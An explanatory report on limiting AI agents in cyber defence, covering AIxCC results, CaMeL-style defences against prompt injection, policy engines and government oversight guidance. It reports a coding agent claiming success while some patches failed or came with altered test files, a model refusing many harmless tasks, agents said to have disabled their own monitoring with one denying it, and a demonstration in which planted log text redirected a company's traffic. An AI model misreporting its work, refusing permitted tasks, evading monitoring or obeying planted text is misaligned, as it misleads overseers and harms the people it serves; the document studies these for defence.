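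This suits a property such as "never crashes", which means the same thing for every library. Most of the errors the AIxCC reviewers found were of another kind, such as the wrong colours in libavif. To rule those out, someone who understands image conversion would have to write down what the right colours are.

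## How much adaptability the limits cost

Written requirements cover only the cases their writers thought of, whether they define the right colours for an image or the largest payment an agent may make. Adaptability here means success on cases that a system's designers did not foresee. It differs from raw capability, which is how well a model can do a job. A very capable model may still adapt badly if the system's limits prevent it from acting on what it has worked out.

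How much adaptability a limit removes depends partly on what it restricts. Replaying a crashing input tests a result, so the model can look for that input by any method. A fixed plan or a list of permitted actions restricts the steps the model can take.

### Flaws beyond the reach of fuzzing

The AIxCC final provides the best evidence of how much adaptability remains when a system's results are checked. Together, the finalists found 22 of the 29 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. *SoK*, the study of the contest, reports that six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of those flaws, so the gain did not depend on one exceptional design.

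A fuzzer usually improves its inputs in small steps, keeping a changed input if it makes the program run new code and then changing it again. This fails when an almost correct input has the same effect as a useless one. If a program requires a particular eight-byte keyword and compares all eight bytes at once, there are 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years. A language model can read the keyword in the source code and copy it into an input.

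The planted flaws had subtler barriers of the same kind. One in PDFBox required a PDF with a particular type of embedded form, and one in curl required messages in which each field states its own type and length. Reaching some flaws in Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, required getting past encoded text or misleading file links. Two in curl could be reached only through function pointers, which the program uses to choose the next function as it runs, so the route to the flaw is hard to see in the code.

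Conventional tools for targeting changed code added little by comparison. Atlantis and BugBuster both had directed fuzzers, but in delta scans neither found a flaw that all the systems without directed fuzzers had missed.

None of these successes needed a new check. The organisers replayed inputs from models and fuzzers in the same way, and counted a crash regardless of how the system had produced it. This check therefore limits a model's adaptability very little when the goal is to find crashes.

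The 22 flaws probably overstate what a model would find in ordinary software. Fifteen came with a code change that narrowed the search. At least two were contest-style backdoors marked with the word "flag", a hint that real flaws don't have. The 25 flaws that nobody had planted are a stricter test, and each of the seven systems found at least one.

### Flaws that a replay cannot confirm

Even those 25 flaws had to make a program fail through an existing harness, so the scoring left out the five projects without harnesses, including FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices.

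A missing harness is a gap in the checking equipment that someone can fill. A model could write the harness, but one that calls a library incorrectly may crash code that has no flaw, so the harness would need checking too. Flaws that cause no crash, such as OpenAI's example of a session that survives a password change, are a harder case. Replay has nothing to detect, so the limit itself causes the system to miss them.

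Other losses came from poor checks. One planted flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers replayed an input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once and discarded a valid proof. In PDFBox, one harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Crash reports for hangs look nearly identical, so systems treated different flaws as one. The first hang also kept recurring, which stopped the fuzzer from reaching the code behind it. No finalist tried temporarily patching that hang so the fuzzer could continue. Ordinary fuzzing and every finalist missed seven planted flaws, and *SoK* links all but the two cryptographic ones to this harness.

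Uninformative failures also limit repair. Every finalist failed to repair seven of the Java flaws, as did both agents that the researchers tested in the laboratory. Four of the seven were endless loops. Patching systems rely heavily on the stack trace to find the cause, and a hang gives them little information. For one of the seven, a text pattern that takes far too long to match, the researchers suggest adding a conventional tool that analyses such patterns. This would give the model better evidence without loosening the check on its patch.

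### Judging false reports

A maintainer who receives many flaw reports needs to reject false ones as well as confirm true ones. Five of the organisers' 13 reports were false, and systems that relied on crashing inputs could not reject them.

| System | Main basis for its verdicts | Reports judged correctly, of 13 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | A model's judgement | 10 | 9.7 |
| Artiphishell | A model's judgement | 9 | 8.5 |
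| FuzzingBrain | A matching crash, or a model's judgement that the report is true | 7 | 6.2 |
| Atlantis | A matching crash | 6 | 6.0 |
| Buttercup | A matching crash | 1 | 1.0 |

FuzzingBrain let its model confirm a report but never reject one. It answered seven reports correctly and gave no answer on the other six.

The two systems that relied on a model's judgement did best. BugBuster's model judged ten of the 13 reports correctly and Artiphishell's judged nine, but a program that answered "correct" every time would have got eight right. Thirteen reports are too few to show that models are good at this task, but the results do show that a system that uses a model's judgement can at least give an answer.

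Atlantis gave eight verdicts and got two wrong, because it matched crashes to two of the false reports. It compared the place named in each report with information from its crashes, and a real crash can occur near the location of a falsely reported flaw. A stricter comparison might have prevented both errors.

Even with a perfect comparison, a crash test could not reject a report. A formal proof that the named line never reads past its buffer could, within the proof's assumptions, so this is a limit of testing and not of deterministic checks in general. But a proof takes much more effort than a replay, and the finalists judged reports by crashes, lists of suspected flaws and models' assessments.

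### Patches sent without proof

Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, and a system that requires a crashing input before it writes a patch will not repair them. In the AIxCC semifinal, a team's patch counted only if the team also had its own proof of vulnerability. The organisers dropped that rule for the final because it penalised systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

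Three finalists then chose to send patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. All three limited the number per challenge and waited before sending them:

- Theori's RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, and sent such patches only if its patches for proven flaws had been succeeding.
- FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed. It also asked a model whether the patch was a genuine repair or one that an attacker could easily get around.
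- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Waiting gave the system more time to find a crash, but the patch lost points in the meantime. A patch was worth little more than half its starting value by the time Lacrosse would send it.

These three teams had the lowest patch accuracy in the final, but the missing proofs may not be the cause. Their figures also include patches for proven flaws, and each team had other problems, such as FuzzingBrain's failed tests.

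The bundles give slightly more direct evidence. Teams submitted three bundles that paired a patch with one of the organisers' reports, without a crashing input. One of the three was correct, compared with 79 of the 85 that paired a patch with a crash. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they do not favour dropping the requirement for a crashing input.

Requiring proof of a flaw before patching also limits adaptability less than it might seem to. In shadowsocks-libev, the same mistake occurred at five places in one large function, and a single Atlantis patch corrected three planted flaws. Three systems repaired some of these flaws without having a crashing input for them, even though two of the three started a patch only after a crash. The rule determined when the model could start work, but the resulting patch could also fix flaws that had not been proven.

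Unproven patches are also easier to check in a contest than in ordinary use. The organisers could test such a patch against crashing inputs from the other teams, but a maintainer may have no input to replay and would have to judge the patch by reading the code.

### Fixed workflows and general coding agents

Limits can also govern how the model works before anything reaches the final check. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of organising a patching system, using 19 Java flaws from AIxCC delta scans:

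- In a fixed workflow, conventional code picks out suspicious functions, asks the model to rewrite them and tests the result. If the patch fails, the error goes into the next request.
- A single agent chooses when to search the code, edit it or run the tests, using tools built for the purpose.
- A multi-agent system gives separate agents the jobs of finding context, diagnosing the cause, planning, writing, testing and reviewing failures. They can hand work to one another only along permitted routes.
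- A general coding agent, here Claude Code, has a command line and can write its own scripts to explore the program.

A repair counted if it stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. The table also gives the median number of tokens, calculated from the researchers' figures for 17 of the flaws. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and vendors charge for.

| Design | Repaired with GPT-5, of 19 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, of 19 | Median tokens per repair (GPT-5; Sonnet 4.5) |
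|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 8,000; 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 10,000; 95,000 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 | 8 | 92,000; 111,000 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 | Not tested; 179,000 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the number of repairs rose from 10 to 13 to 16 as a single model was given more freedom. The fixed workflow came from FuzzingBrain, which several of the researchers had helped to build, so it is unlikely to have been implemented carelessly. One weakness of such a workflow is that it selects functions from the crash report, so the model may never see a defect in a shared variable defined elsewhere.

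With GPT-5, however, the fixed workflow repaired as many flaws as the single agent. It repaired one fewer than the multi-agent system, at a small fraction of the cost. How much a rigid design reduces the number of repairs therefore seems to depend on the model. A difference of three repairs out of 19 could also be luck, and many wrong patches pass functional tests.

The most revealing case is an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates programs running on many machines. Claude Code, the less restricted agent, failed to repair it because nothing forced it to keep testing. It made a change, decided that the change was sufficient and stopped before testing it fully. The other six combinations of design and model all repaired the flaw. The fixed workflow on GPT-5 needed 2,856 tokens, while the multi-agent system on the same model made 60 agent calls and used about 586,000 tokens.

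Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, they rejected three of its patches, which either failed the functional tests or came with altered test files. The agent's freedom to explore the code was useful, and a system can keep it while removing the agent's unhelpful freedom to decide when it has finished. To do this, the system runs the tests outside the agent's control and sends failures back to it.

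The designs also failed on different flaws, and each of the 19 was repaired by at least one of the seven combinations. That supports running more than one design behind the same check, at least where the extra cost is acceptable.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

An agent that has to read hostile text needs a different sort of limit, because a test after the event cannot recall a payment or an email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents such text from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file:

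1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the file. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the amount and the payee, and makes the payment.
2. Conventional software runs the program. To extract the amount, it passes the text to a second model, which cannot call any tools and can only return a value.
3. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply data rules, such as refusing a payment whose details came from an untrusted file.

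An instruction planted in the file cannot add a step to the program, but it can still change a value or affect which existing branch runs, which is why the data rules exist.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how the fixed plan alone affects task completion, with no data rules switched on. They tested teams of agents in which a coordinator hands tasks to specialists, and every agent ran CaMeL. The tests used AssetOpsBench, which contains tasks about managing industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tasks among several agents. The figures are the shares of tasks completed without an attack.

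| Model | AssetOpsBench, unprotected | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, unprotected | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The average loss was more than 20 percentage points on each benchmark. In return, the share of successful attacks on MultiAgentDojo fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Stronger models generally lost less, presumably because they write better plans, but the pattern is uneven. Fable 5 lost about 21 points on AssetOpsBench, while GPT-5.5 lost only about 5. Fable 5 scored low on MultiAgentDojo partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced its score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

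Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and learns that it needs a second one, it can fetch it. CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated the need. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that for some tasks no model can determine the steps without seeing the untrusted content, and showing it that content would break the guarantee. This limit also helps explain why CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in the ActGov tests, since those tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way.

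An intrusion investigation has much the same structure. The analyst reads one log, notices an unfamiliar account and decides to look at that account's logins. A program written before anyone had opened the first log would need a branch for every such discovery, so the limits might well reduce adaptability more in an investigation than in these benchmarks.

Some of the loss was easier to avoid. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, but the benchmarks' tool descriptions did not explain what the output looked like. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that explanation to every description before CaMeL could perform reasonably.

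### What the data rules add to the cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of the data rules separately by running CaMeL with and without them. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. Switching the rules on reduced the number of completed runs, out of 48, from 32 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL had the fixed plan both with and without the rules, so this loss is in addition to the one Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

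*SPA* (2026) describes a related design and reports a similar drop, from 53% of AgentDojo tasks completed to 29%. With its data rules on, about 53% of runs ended in a rejection, typically because the plan passed something from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Without the rules, four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the rules stopped all four. These attacks all involved the same banking task, and an organisation might accept the lost tasks to protect a system that can move money. No attack succeeded in the office, Slack and travel tasks even without the rules, so any tasks lost there gave no extra protection in this test.

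Garby and colleagues then built an agent called Randori, which recovered most of the lost tasks with its data rules always on. It completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Two changes seem to have helped. Randori first tests its program on invented data, so it can correct mistakes before it handles untrusted text. The planning model can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as taking the payment details from the file the user named.

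With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL with its rules on completed 18 runs, Randori without endorsements completed 26, and Randori with endorsements completed 31. This suggests that 8 of the 13 additional runs came from a better-built system that was just as strict about untrusted data. The other 5 required an exception to the rule, because a task such as paying the bill in a file is impossible if nothing in the file may influence a payment. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and this split could be quite different on a larger set.

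The exception allowed two of the 1,296 attacks to succeed. Both were on the same task, in which the user tells the agent to pay whatever the file requests and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. A rule about where data came from cannot distinguish an honest bill from a forged one in the same file, so blocking the forged bill this way would block the honest one as well.

CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when agents work together, because text that one agent treats as data may reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues corrected this with multi-CaMeL, a version that sends data between agents through a separate channel. No attack in their tests succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered scores by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The extra drop was larger on MultiAgentDojo, where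 GPT-4.1's score fell from 38.1% to 24.7%.

### Language models and trained defenders in a simulator

The closest thing to a controlled comparison for live response comes from CybORG, a simulator in which software defenders and attackers compete for control of a network. Most defenders built for it use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many trial runs which actions score best. In CAGE Challenge 4, a contest based on the simulator, five defenders each protect part of a network. They can inspect a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore a machine from a clean copy, or block and allow traffic between zones. The score falls when ordinary users lose service or the attacker does damage, so a result nearer zero is better.

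Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, compared a team of trained defenders with a team run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The trained team scored better, averaging −493 against the language-model team's −2,547. It was also faster, taking 45 seconds where the language-model team took 78 minutes. Against an attacker that concentrated on damaging critical services, the language-model team scored worse than a network with no active defenders.

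The model lost heavily, but the contest was uneven. Each test had only two simulated episodes, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. The trained defenders had been trained to maximise this score, while the researchers deliberately did not give the model the scoring rules. Each decision started from a new prompt containing only the latest observations and the last action, so the model could not track an attack over time. Castro and colleagues also found that models sometimes misread messages from other defenders.

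The two teams' lists of actions were nearly the same, but the researchers left out Monitor, which the simulator performs automatically, and Sleep, which lets a defender wait. Leaving out Sleep may have mattered. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the simulator, found that it silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy with an earlier one, and deducts a point if the discarded order was to restore a machine. The two leading trained defenders include code that checks whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that code, the defenders lost about 100 and 146 points per episode.

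A model that could not choose to wait would have had many orders discarded. But this effect is small compared with a gap of more than 2,000 points, so most of the gap probably has other causes. The short list of actions is unlikely to be one of them, because the trained team did much better with almost the same list.

Trained defenders may adapt less well than their scores suggest. Castro and colleagues found that their own did about equally well against several kinds of attacker. But *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls the top entries in an earlier CAGE contest "very brittle". One of them had separate strategies for two known attackers. Against a slowed-down version of one, it chose the strategy meant for the other and did very badly. Rice and colleagues designed an attacker that did more damage than the standard one, and the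 losses of both leading defenders rose about sixfold. Part of that rise came from the attacker being more harmful to any defender, so it doesn't measure only a failure to adapt.

These comparisons cannot show how much adaptability a defender loses by being limited to a fixed list of actions, because CybORG offers no action outside the list. A fair test would need a richer simulated network, a current model, and two versions of the same agent, one restricted and one not.

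In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model instead advises a defender during the defender's training. The model recommends actions for particular machines, a program validates the recommendations, and the defender earns a bonus for choosing one of them. In the larger of the two settings, the defender has 145 possible actions, but the model may recommend only inspecting a machine, removing malicious processes or restoring the machine. The defender can therefore still learn to use decoys, which the model cannot recommend.

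## When the checking machinery fails

Engineers accept some loss of adaptability because they expect fixed checks to be more dependable than the model. The checks usually are, since they return the same result every time. But they depend on other software to build the program, start the test, store the result and send it on. In the AIxCC final, failures were often in this surrounding software.

### Breakdowns in the AIxCC final

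The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. *SoK*, the study of the contest, found no activity from Buttercup after the third phase or from RoboDuck after the fourth. Both had been competitive until then, and their teams were not allowed to restart them.

The systems stopped at a bad time, because 21 of the 63 planted flaws were in three C projects (Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd) whose challenges all came in the third phase or later. The organisers wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates, so they had made most of these flaws easy for a fuzzer to find. A system that was still running could earn points on these projects with ordinary methods.

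Lacrosse, which finished last, produced more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability for a single flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. A replay would have confirmed each proof, because each one did trigger the flaw. A check that tests inputs one at a time cannot detect that all but the first few are redundant.

BugBuster found flaws well but lost most of its patch points because of a fault in the software that submitted patches. Atlantis and Buttercup each earned about twice as many points for patches as for proofs of vulnerability, while BugBuster earned only a fifth as many for patches as for proofs. Its team had put stability first, but lkmidas writes that the organisers' final rulings on duplicates came late, so the team wrote the components that select and submit patches very close to the deadline and had little time to test them. He also recalls that the team restarted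 its tests whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran uninterrupted for long. A fault with no clear error message could go unnoticed for a long time.

FuzzingBrain had a different problem in the second practice round. Several of its search strategies ran at once and saved their inputs in the same folder under the same file name. One strategy would find an input that crashed the program, and another would overwrite the file with a failed attempt before the system submitted it. The test had worked correctly, but its result applied to the overwritten input. In a retrospective on the contest, team members Huang, Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain submitted many false proofs as a result. They also say that an AI coding tool generated more than 90% of the system's roughly 100,000 lines of code. People make this kind of mistake too, but the "conventional" software that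 checks a model's output may also be largely written by a model.

The winning system, Atlantis, was not supposed to alter harnesses, so its patching code skipped any source file with "fuzz" in its path. This rule had worked on every project the team had tried. Hours before the deadline, the team found in a last test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. Every file in a project with such a name would have matched the rule, and Atlantis would have patched nothing. Patches, and bundles that nearly all included one, later earned 307 of its 392.8 points. Team Atlanta discovered afterwards that no project in the final had such a name, so the rule would have done no harm.

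### Valid findings that systems discarded

A check can also run as its programmers intended and still reject good work. For example, some systems ran the input for the systemd flaw only once and so missed the crash.

Repeated runs also help with flaws that appear at random. If an input crashes a program on 5% of runs, a single run misses the crash 95% of the time, while the organisers' 100 runs would all miss it with a probability of

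0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. But each extra run takes time. Replaying Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs 100 times each would have meant 120,000 runs for one flaw. In the first practice round, BugBuster already could not test crashes as fast as its fuzzers produced them.

Some systems discarded findings when they removed duplicates. Those that grouped crashes by function treated the five flaws in shadowsocks-libev as one.

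Other losses came from projects that broke assumptions built into the systems. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses of 455 MB each, so one build takes more than 21 GB. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory. PDFBox downloaded its own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer and bypassed the one that the teams had prepared. Atlantis gave its patching agents 30 minutes per flaw, but building Wireshark took most of that time. One flaw therefore went unrepaired, although MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's agents, could repair it in the laboratory.

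Together, the two laboratory agents correctly repaired nine flaws that every finalist failed to fix. Most finalists had patching agents of similar ability, so *SoK* attributes these failures to missing proofs of vulnerability, overloaded schedules and breakdowns.

### Stability, accuracy and the ranking

*SoK* concludes that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. The evidence for stability is strongest when comparing Atlantis with RoboDuck. Both systems were running when nearly all the Java projects arrived, and Atlantis led by only 16 points on those projects. It led by 166 points on the C projects. Stability explains less of Atlantis's lead over Buttercup, which it also beat by 58 points on Java, even though a fault kept Atlantis from working on any of the challenges for POI, an office-document library with 7 of the 23 Java flaws.

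The effect of accuracy is easier to measure because DARPA published the share of each team's submissions that were accurate, and the accuracy penalty can be added back to the scores.

| System | Accurate submissions | Points before the penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 91.3% | 393.2 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 89.3% | 220.0 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 44.4% | 227.0 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 53.8% | 167.2 | 153.7 |
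| Artiphishell | 94.8% | 136.0 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 89.2% | 105.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 42.9% | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The penalty changed the order of only RoboDuck and Buttercup, but that swap was worth $1.5 million in prize money. Before DARPA released the full data, Trail of Bits believed that accuracy had helped it finish second. But Artiphishell had the highest accuracy and finished fifth, so accuracy mattered much less than continuing to find and repair flaws.

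The study's more surprising claim is that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the planted flaws, and the two simple patching agents each correctly repaired about half of all 63. Suppose a system found those 34 flaws and repaired 17 of them. A flaw that it only found would be worth up to 2 points. A flaw that it also repaired would be worth up to 12, made up of 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. The maximum would be

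17 × 2 + 17 × 12 = 238

Later submissions earned fewer points, so the system's actual score would depend on its speed. If it submitted everything a fifth of the way through each challenge, it would earn about 214 points, just enough to beat RoboDuck. Submitting everything halfway through would earn it about 179 points and fourth place.

The claim is plausible but somewhat optimistic, because the laboratory fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw, whereas a contest system would have had to divide its computers among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. Still, a system with no original techniques could have come close to third place by running without interruption and working quickly, which is a strong argument for spending more effort on testing.

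### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A much larger failure of a fixed check involved no language model. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released an update for its Falcon sensor, the program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices.

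CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it got through. The update was a file of patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour. One program, the Content Validator, checked such files before release. Another, the Content Interpreter, ran on each customer's computer and compared the patterns with what was happening there. The fault developed over five months:

1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.
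2. In the tests and the first patterns released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The interpreter had no need to look at the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
3. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved it because the definition said there would be 21 values.
4. The interpreter tried to read the 21st value and read past the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

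The validator would have approved that file every time because it checked patterns against the definition, which was wrong. CrowdStrike had also run 12 automated test cases for this type of pattern, but all of them used the wildcard, so they could not expose the mistake. Comparing the number of values in the definition with the number in the code would have exposed it, and CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the outage.

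Fuzzers with sanitizers are good at finding memory errors such as reading past the end of a list. After the outage, CrowdStrike fuzzed the code that handles this type of pattern and began extending the fuzzing to other types. It also added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, so a future mistake in the validator need not crash the computer.

### Staged release and the reach of an automatic action

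The faulty file did so much damage because CrowdStrike had not released it in stages. The company now tries each new pattern on a small test group, then sends it to successively larger groups of customers, waiting after each step to check for problems. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The company reported about 99% of its Windows sensors back online on 29 July, ten days after the update. Anyone writing a policy that lets an agent take any "reversible" action should therefore consider whether people can reverse the consequences as well as the command.

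CrowdStrike sends out these patterns quickly to counter new attacks, so staged release leaves the last customers to receive one unprotected for longer. Staged release also catches only failures that someone notices between stages. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a pattern that fails to detect an attack could pass through every stage unnoticed. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these updates, and therefore how much delay to accept.

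The same reasoning applies to an agent that responds to intrusions. If an analyst mistakes a harmless accounting program for malware, one company loses a computer for a while, but a vendor's agent may repeat that mistake for every customer who uses the program. A separate limit for each customer gives little protection. With 10,000 customers and a cap of five disconnections an hour for each, the agent could still disconnect 50,000 computers in an hour. The vendor would need a second limit on the total and would have to release new versions of the agent in stages, as it does with other updates.

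### Hostile text in logs, code and messages

These failures were all accidents. Attackers can also cause failures on purpose, because defenders' agents spend much of their time reading text that attackers wrote. A log may record the text of a hostile request, an attacker writes all of a phishing email, and anyone can put a comment in code they submit to an open-source project.

Díaz and colleagues explain that prompt injection is hard to prevent inside the model because the system's instructions, the user's request and the material to be read all reach it in one prompt, and current models do not separate them rigorously. An agent that works in a loop is more exposed, since each round can bring in more hostile text or build on an earlier mistake. If the agent keeps a memory, it may also store a planted sentence as fact and act on it later in an unrelated case.

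*The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in which an agent read text planted in a company's security logs and redirected the company's web and email traffic. One leading coding agent followed the planted instruction in nine of ten attempts. Tenet also counted 48 organisations whose set-up had the same weakness. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

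Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but even a much lower one would be a problem, because an attacker can plant text again and again. Suppose an agent obeys only one planted instruction in 100, and each attempt is independent. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Training the model to resist such text is worthwhile, but a defender cannot rely on it alone for actions that could do serious harm.

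Checks on findings and patches are less exposed to this problem, because a misleading comment cannot change what a program does when it runs. However, testing a project requires building and running it, and a malicious project could attack the machine testing it. The sandbox therefore has to protect the checking software from the project's code, as well as keep bad patches away from real users.

### What a permission rule still guarantees

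A permission rule still holds when an attacker has completely misled the model. If an agent may disconnect laptops but never servers, no planted text can make it disconnect a server. In Tenet's demonstration, a rule that let the agent propose but not approve changes to the company's internet settings would have stopped the redirection if the person or program reviewing the change had recognised it as wrong.

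The guarantee depends on how the policy engine is built. Every action must pass through it, including anything the agent does by running a script. The engine must also get its facts from sources that an attacker cannot write to. If it relies on the agent's summary to identify a machine, an attacker could plant text that makes a server look like a laptop. The agent must also be unable to change the rules or switch off the software that enforces them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

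Even a perfect policy engine does not guarantee that the agent chooses the right target. Planted text might lead the agent to mistake a healthy laptop for the infected one. The agent would then disconnect the healthy laptop, the engine would allow it, and the intruder would still control the infected one. The engine's record would show only a permitted action.

This can happen without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike" but has more than one contact named Mike, so the agent sends confidential information to the wrong person. Similarly, an agent that disconnects laptops could disconnect the wrong one if a company gives its laptops nearly identical names.

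A stricter rule could let the agent disconnect only the machine on which a sensor raised the alert, with the check using the sensor's record instead of the agent's account. Planted text could then no longer make the agent disconnect an unrelated laptop. But intruders move between machines, so the machine that most needs disconnecting may be a different one. In that case, the rule would block the correct response unless a person could approve an exception.

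Díaz and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions to what its current task requires, because an agent with more permissions can do more harm. An agent investigating a single phishing email might be allowed only to quarantine that message and suspend the one account that opened it. If the email deceived the agent, the agent could at worst suspend that account wrongly or leave a hijacked account active. A person or program must still identify the right account before granting the permission, without relying on the text of the email.

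## Can people approve actions at the speed of an attack?

Someone has to decide whether an agent may suspend an account, either when the agent asks, with the account and the evidence on the screen, or months earlier, by setting conditions under which the agent may suspend any account. Government agencies favour approval at the time of the request for actions that could do serious harm. Critics reply that an intruder may have moved on before anyone answers, and that people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

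### What the official guidance asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency distinguishes three arrangements:

- A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens.
- A person *on the loop* watches the agent work and can intervene.
- With people *out of the loop*, the agent acts without human review.

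The NCSC does not want a person to approve everything. It tells organisations to work out how much autonomy the job needs and how much risk they can accept. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight, limits enforced by software, and a named person or group responsible for the agent. Someone must also be able to "pull the plug" at any moment, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. Halting the agent during an attack could leave its response unfinished, for example with two infected machines isolated and a third still connected.

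In May, Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) had published stricter guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Disconnecting a company's main server would presumably count too. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest that several agents approve the action together. This is a weak safeguard if the agents share an error, as they did over the non-existent OpenSSL flaw.

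The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could be manipulated into classifying a server shutdown as routine. So even case-by-case approval depends on a rule that someone wrote in advance.

ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend that an agent, by default, stop and refer the case to a person when it is uncertain. This is sensible for purchasing, where an unpaid invoice can wait, but an agent that stops during an intrusion leaves the intruder free to continue.

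There is a little evidence that human review helps. An incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, as summarised by the accountancy body ICAEW, identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage agents did in a test. That is one incident, and it does not show how quickly a reviewer would have to act against a human intruder.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

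The NCSC set out its fullest argument on 21 September 2026 in *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The piece opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) explains Chismon's argument that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure. Automated tools do well when success is clear, as it is for attackers, whose exploits either work or don't. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on the live systems they are protecting, so a patch that takes down remote access or a firewall rule that breaks a business function can cause the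 disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

The first step fits response much better than it fits the search for flaws. In the AIxCC final, the systems could try thousands of inputs on a copy of a program without harming anyone, and could clearly tell whether it crashed. Finding flaws is the part of defence that most resembles attack, which may be why automation has gone furthest there.

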